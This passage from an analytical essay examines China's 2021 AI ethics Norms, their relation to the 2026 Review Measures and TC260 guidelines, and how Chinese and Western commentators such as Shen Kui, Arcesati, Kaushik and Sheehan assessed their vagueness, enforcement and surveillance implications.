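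The wording of the 2026 Review Measures gives some evidence of a link to the Norms. Article 3 of the Review Measures repeats the five principles of the 2023 measures and adds two, "protect privacy and security" (保护隐私安全) and "ensure controllability and trustworthiness" (确保可控可信). Both phrases are identical to headings in Article 3 of the Norms. The opening articles of the two documents also share a longer phrase, the aim to "promote fairness, justice, harmony, safety" (促进公平、公正、和谐、安全), which the opening article of the 2023 measures lacks.

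The 2026 text quite possibly reuses some phrases from the Norms, or both may draw on common official language. The Norms are less likely to have been its template, because the 2025 draft had no privacy criterion, and a drafter working from the Norms would hardly have missed privacy, which is one of their six principles.

The ideas are also common internationally, so Chinese officials could have drawn all six criteria from sources other than the Norms. Geopolitechs finds the criteria broadly in line with the OECD's AI principles and the EU's AI Act, though with more emphasis on control and risk prevention. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, adopted two months after the Norms, also covers fairness, privacy, human oversight, transparency, responsibility and literacy.

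### The 2026 pilot and the TC260 guidelines

In May 2026 MIIT launched a pilot programme to test the review system in selected cities. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as reasons for it. The programme ran from 1 June to 30 November and required provincial authorities to conduct at least three expert reviews, according to *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards. SESEC reports that cities were to use existing guidelines on AI ethics risk assessment and generative AI ethics as reference standards, but does not mention the Norms.

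Also in May, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications. *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) reports that Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the drafters. The guidelines create no new rules, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026).

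The TC260 guidelines are closer in form to the Norms than the 2026 Review Measures are, because the guidelines give separate advice to developers, service providers and users. Under the guidelines, service providers should guarantee a right to opt out and prepare for emergencies, much as in Articles 16 and 17 of the Norms. The guidelines have no separate set of duties for officials.

SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) lists the guidelines' nine principles. Seven match Article 3 of the 2026 Review Measures, in the same order. The other two are agile co-governance and inclusive sharing, which includes a warning against monopolies. Both closely resemble principles from 2019, but the official interpretation mentions neither the 2019 Principles nor the Norms.

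The Committee does not appear to have revised the Norms since 2021. The text predates ChatGPT's release by more than a year and contains no provisions specific to generative AI.

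## How did Chinese and Western commentators read the Norms?

Few commentators discussed the Norms at length. Chinese scholars who mention them mostly give them a sentence or two, as one of many examples of AI soft law. Most Western commentary appeared within four months of the release.

### Xue Lan's case for the Norms

Xue Lan, the Committee's chair, argued that AI needs governance for the sake of its own development. He told Schwarzman College that if people ignore a new technology's small problems, these can build up into large ones until all of society opposes the technology and it can't develop any further. He described innovation and governance as two wheels that together move AI forward.

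China had already seen some such opposition. In August 2019 users of the face-swapping app ZAO objected almost at once to how it handled their data, and regulators ordered its parent company to take corrective action, according to MERICS. The same year someone sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for introducing face recognition at its entrance, and won. In a survey that year, more than 70 per cent of respondents worried about privacy violations from facial recognition.

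Xue Lan's argument gives companies a reason to avoid harms that many people notice and can complain about, but much less reason to avoid harms that nobody hears about or that affect a small or unpopular group. The job applicant in the CV-screening example may never learn that software rejected her, so she is unlikely to turn against the technology.

In *论软法的实施机制* (2024), Peking University law professor Shen Kui borrows an image from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, comparing ethics in AI to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aircraft.

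### Chinese scholars on vagueness and lack of force

Shen Kui credits the Norms with setting out their six principles "fairly systematically" (比较系统地). But he argues that AI ethics codes in general have an "effectiveness deficit" (实效赤字), meaning that they achieve far too little for the effort that goes into producing them. In his view, nobody can enforce them, their terms are too abstract to guide engineers, and companies that follow them may lose ground to faster rivals. He also sees a paradox in the fact that developers may build privacy-protecting systems with data collected by invading people's privacy.

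His evidence comes from other codes. By 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation, had collected more than 160 sets of AI ethics guidelines, and only ten had any mechanism for putting them into practice. The collection included the 2019 Principles but predated the Norms.

He also cites an experiment at North Carolina State University in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers answered eleven multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions at work. One group was told to use the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and the other group had not seen it. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

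The experiment is only weak evidence about the Norms, because it tested whether reading a code changes an individual's choices, and the Norms could also work through an organisation's procedures. If a company adds the opt-out in Article 16 to its product requirements, its engineers will build it whether or not they have read the article.

Shen Kui still thinks such codes are worth having, since they take less time to write and revise than laws. To make them more effective, he suggests certifying companies that comply and making compliance a condition of government purchases. The purchasing condition could be powerful in China, where the government is often a major customer of AI companies. But the government would have to apply ethical conditions to its own purchases, including surveillance systems.

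Zeng Xiong, Liang Zheng and Zhang Hui are more critical in *人工智能软法治理的优化进路* (2024). They list the Norms among China's national policy documents on AI and complain that most of the country's AI soft law has no penalties or supervision, so nobody can verify its effects. Zeng, Liang and Zhang found no published review cases or transparency reports from Megvii, Tencent or Alibaba, although all three companies had set up ethics committees. They want the state to turn soft law into binding law once it has matured.

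This criticism comes from close to the Committee. Liang works at a Tsinghua institute on AI governance that Xue Lan directed in 2021, and a Megvii executive sat on the Committee. MERICS also had doubts about Megvii's ethics committee, because a foreign expert the company listed as a member said he had never joined.

An earlier article in the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* is milder. In *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策*, Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu (2021) mention the Norms once, in a list of Chinese codes, and find strong agreement among the codes on values such as privacy and clear responsibility. They don't criticise the Norms directly, but they recommend detailed, practical rules for particular fields, as well as ethics committees in companies and research institutes, which suggests that they thought general codes were not enough.

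They also favour a "systems" approach, in which society adjusts the people and institutions around AI as well as the technology. They credit the 2019 Principles with this approach but don't say whether the Norms share it. The Norms seem to, since Article 22 calls on users to learn to operate AI competently and five of the duties are for managers.

The scholars' concern about enforcement has lasted. *人工智能领域中软法治理的国际实践与中国思索* (2026), a Chinese article on AI soft law around the world, finds such guidance hard to enforce and recommends combining it with binding law.

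The warmest assessment is in the state-run magazine Beijing Review. *Reigning in AI* (2023), by the director of a human rights centre at the Beijing Institute of Technology, calls the Norms "seminal" and connects them to the idea that "living a happy life is the primary human right". This treats human rights mainly as a matter of welfare, and much less as a limit on what the state may do. MERICS had warned that the mention of human rights in the 2019 Principles did not imply support for liberal democratic values. The two sources largely agree on what the Chinese documents mean by human rights, but disagree about whether that meaning is a good thing.

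### Arcesati's "heavy-handed model"

Soon after the Norms were released, Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at MERICS, told Xinmei Shen of the *South China Morning Post* that they were the Chinese government's first "specification" on AI ethics, after a period with only high-level principles.

The Norms are more detailed than the 2019 Principles, but "specification" suggests a document that an engineer could test a product against, and few of the eighteen duties are that precise. The Chinese word, 规范, can mean either "norm" or "specification". It also appears in the title of China's Personal Information Security Specification, a technical standard.

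Arcesati also saw the Norms as "a clear message to tech giants" whose businesses depend on recommendation algorithms. No article of the Norms mentions them. Article 16 comes closest, because an easy way to leave the "AI mode" could let users turn off a personalised feed. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had addressed those companies much more directly a month earlier, when it published draft rules on recommendation algorithms.

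More broadly, she claimed that China was choosing a "heavy-handed model", in which the state tries to manage the long-term effects of AI, "from social alienation to existential risks". She found Chinese officials "remarkably forward-looking".

The Norms alone don't support this. They set no penalties and mention neither of those risks. The principle that AI must always remain under human control would matter if AI threatened humanity's survival, but it applies equally to a faulty warehouse robot. The Committee had also dropped its 2019 call for research into the risks of more advanced AI. Arcesati may have been describing Chinese AI policy as a whole, which her comment fits better.

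Chinese academics, at least, were thinking about the distant future. Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, reviewed 262 Chinese journal articles on AI ethics, nearly all from 2019 and 2020. Threats to human agency, including a possible AI "singularity", came up 88 times, behind only privacy (99) and equality (95). The Norms have a principle corresponding to each of these three concerns, but none for unemployment, which came up 41 times.

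### The surveillance objection

Angshuman Kaushik, a researcher in AI policy, gave the harshest reading. In *AI Ethics*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute on 11 November 2021, Kaushik (2021) found it "quite mystifying" that China would issue such a code. He pointed to facial recognition that tracks Uyghurs, emotion detection software that the authorities used on them in Xinjiang, and the social credit system.

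The Committee's membership gives his objection further support, since MERICS listed Megvii among several companies associated with software for tracking minorities.

Software that singles out an ethnic group is hard to reconcile with Article 13, which calls on developers to strive for non-discriminatory systems. But the Norms give a Uyghur tracked by such software nobody to complain to. Officials could even defend the tracking by citing Article 20, which forbids harm to national security, since the Party presents its Xinjiang policy as a response to terrorism.

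According to MERICS, China's leaders see no contradiction here, because they rank security and stability above individual rights. They restrict how companies use personal data while leaving the police and other state bodies almost free to collect it. If so, the Committee could sincerely want to protect consumers from companies without expecting the Norms to restrain the police. This seems more plausible than the code being a pretence, since Chinese regulators were already acting against companies over privacy.

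The trade publication Biometric Update reached a similar conclusion in October 2021. Its article *Has China beat the West to detailed AI governance rules?* guessed that the Norms probably applied only outside government. That is wrong about the text, which also covers officials, but it may well be right about the practical effect.

Biometric Update also said that the rules "still feel conceptual". That is fair for most of the duties, but less so for the notice and opt-out in Article 16. It based this judgement on other outlets' reports. It could not find the document and suggested that the government might have removed it, although MOST had posted the full text on 26 September.

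Kaushik had a separate complaint, that the code was "very loosely drafted" and seemed rushed. Some of the faults he lists come from a poor English translation:

- He objects that "inclusiveness and inclusiveness" means nothing, but the Chinese has two different words, 普惠性 (benefits that reach everyone) and 包容性 (inclusiveness).
- He quotes an instruction to managers to "rush for quick success", but the Chinese tells them not to.
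- He asks how "morals" differ from "ethics", but 伦理道德 is a common set phrase that covers both.

The Chinese text supports his other complaints. The Norms apply to "other relevant institutions" without defining them, and make humans ultimately responsible without specifying which ones.

### Sheehan's reply and his three approaches

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, warned against dismissing documents like the Norms. In *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (2022), he wrote that people who saw them as "little more than a fig leaf" risked missing regulatory changes that would affect AI development around the world, though he acknowledged that China's record of surveillance made that view tempting. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he described a more general form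 of the same dismissal, that Chinese AI rules are unimportant because Xi Jinping and the Party can ignore them.

Sheehan does not dispute the surveillance. His best examples are rules that change what companies must do, and such rules can matter even if the Party exempts itself. But those rules come from the CAC, and the Norms are much weaker, so his reply is a better defense of Chinese AI regulation in general than of the Norms.

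In his January 2022 article, Sheehan distinguished three approaches to governing AI, each backed by a different part of the Chinese bureaucracy. He considered the CAC's approach the most mature and influential. Its draft of August 2021 contained thirty rules for the algorithms that recommend videos, news and search results. Under one, companies had to "vigorously disseminate positive energy", a political demand. Others required companies to be able to explain their algorithms and to remedy any infringement of users' rights by an algorithm. The final rules took effect on 1 March 2022, and Shen Kui classes them as hard law. Soon after the draft, the CAC and other regulators published a three-year road map for governing all internet algorithms.

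The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, focused on testing. In July 2021 it published China's first white paper on "trustworthy AI" with a research lab at JD.com, and in November it issued its first certificates for facial recognition systems. Sheehan thought that certification might speed up research into how AI systems reach their decisions, or become a way for certifiers to enrich themselves.

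MOST's approach was the lightest of the three. It published ethical guidance and relied on companies and researchers to supervise themselves. Sheehan counted the Norms as part of this approach, along with the ministry's July 2021 draft guidelines on ethics review committees.

The differences are easiest to see with explainability. Article 12 of the Norms calls on developers to improve it, the CAC's rules hold companies responsible for it, and CAICT's tests could eventually measure it. Sheehan expected the approaches to depend on each other in this way. He also thought many practical problems would first arise in companies' own ethics committees.

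### Comparison with OECD and UNESCO principles

Sheehan compared MOST's approach to that of UNESCO and the OECD, which publish AI principles and encourage countries and companies to adopt them. MOST's reliance on voluntary guidance is more surprising than theirs, because they cannot pass laws for their members, while China's government can legislate.

The content is similar too. In 2020 the British innovation foundation Nesta found that China's existing AI principles largely matched those elsewhere. According to MERICS, China has not joined the OECD's principles but did sign the G20's, which draw on them.

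Zhu describes disagreements over wording at UNESCO. Zeng Yi, a member of the Committee, also sat on the expert group that drafted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. He proposed "harmonious symbiosis" between humans and AI as a core value. Some representatives rejected the terms "harmony" and "a community with a shared future for mankind", so the final text refers to "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". The Norms use both terms in their first principle.

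A more important difference is that the Norms have no clause against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The UNESCO Recommendation, which all 193 member states, including China, adopted in November 2021, says AI should not be used for either. Neither document is binding, but the omission supports Kaushik's objection better than any of the drafting faults he lists.

### Was MOST's approach out of step?

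Sheehan thought self-supervision was "quite out of step" with China's increasingly hands-on regulation of technology, and that this could undermine MOST's efforts. He was right that voluntary guidance would not be enough for the Chinese government. Less than two years later, it made ethics committees compulsory for organisations doing sensitive AI research, and the 2026 Review Measures added procedures specifically for AI.

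The effect on MOST's influence is less clear. The ministry had proposed review committees in July 2021, before Sheehan wrote, so one of its own ideas became binding. Self-supervision has also partly survived, because institutions are still mainly responsible for reviewing their own projects, as Geopolitechs notes. But the 2026 Review Measures don't mention the Norms themselves.

Sheehan also suggested that future rules on self-driving cars or medical AI might give MIIT a chance to take the lead from the CAC. MIIT did gain power, but in ethics review, which had been MOST's field.
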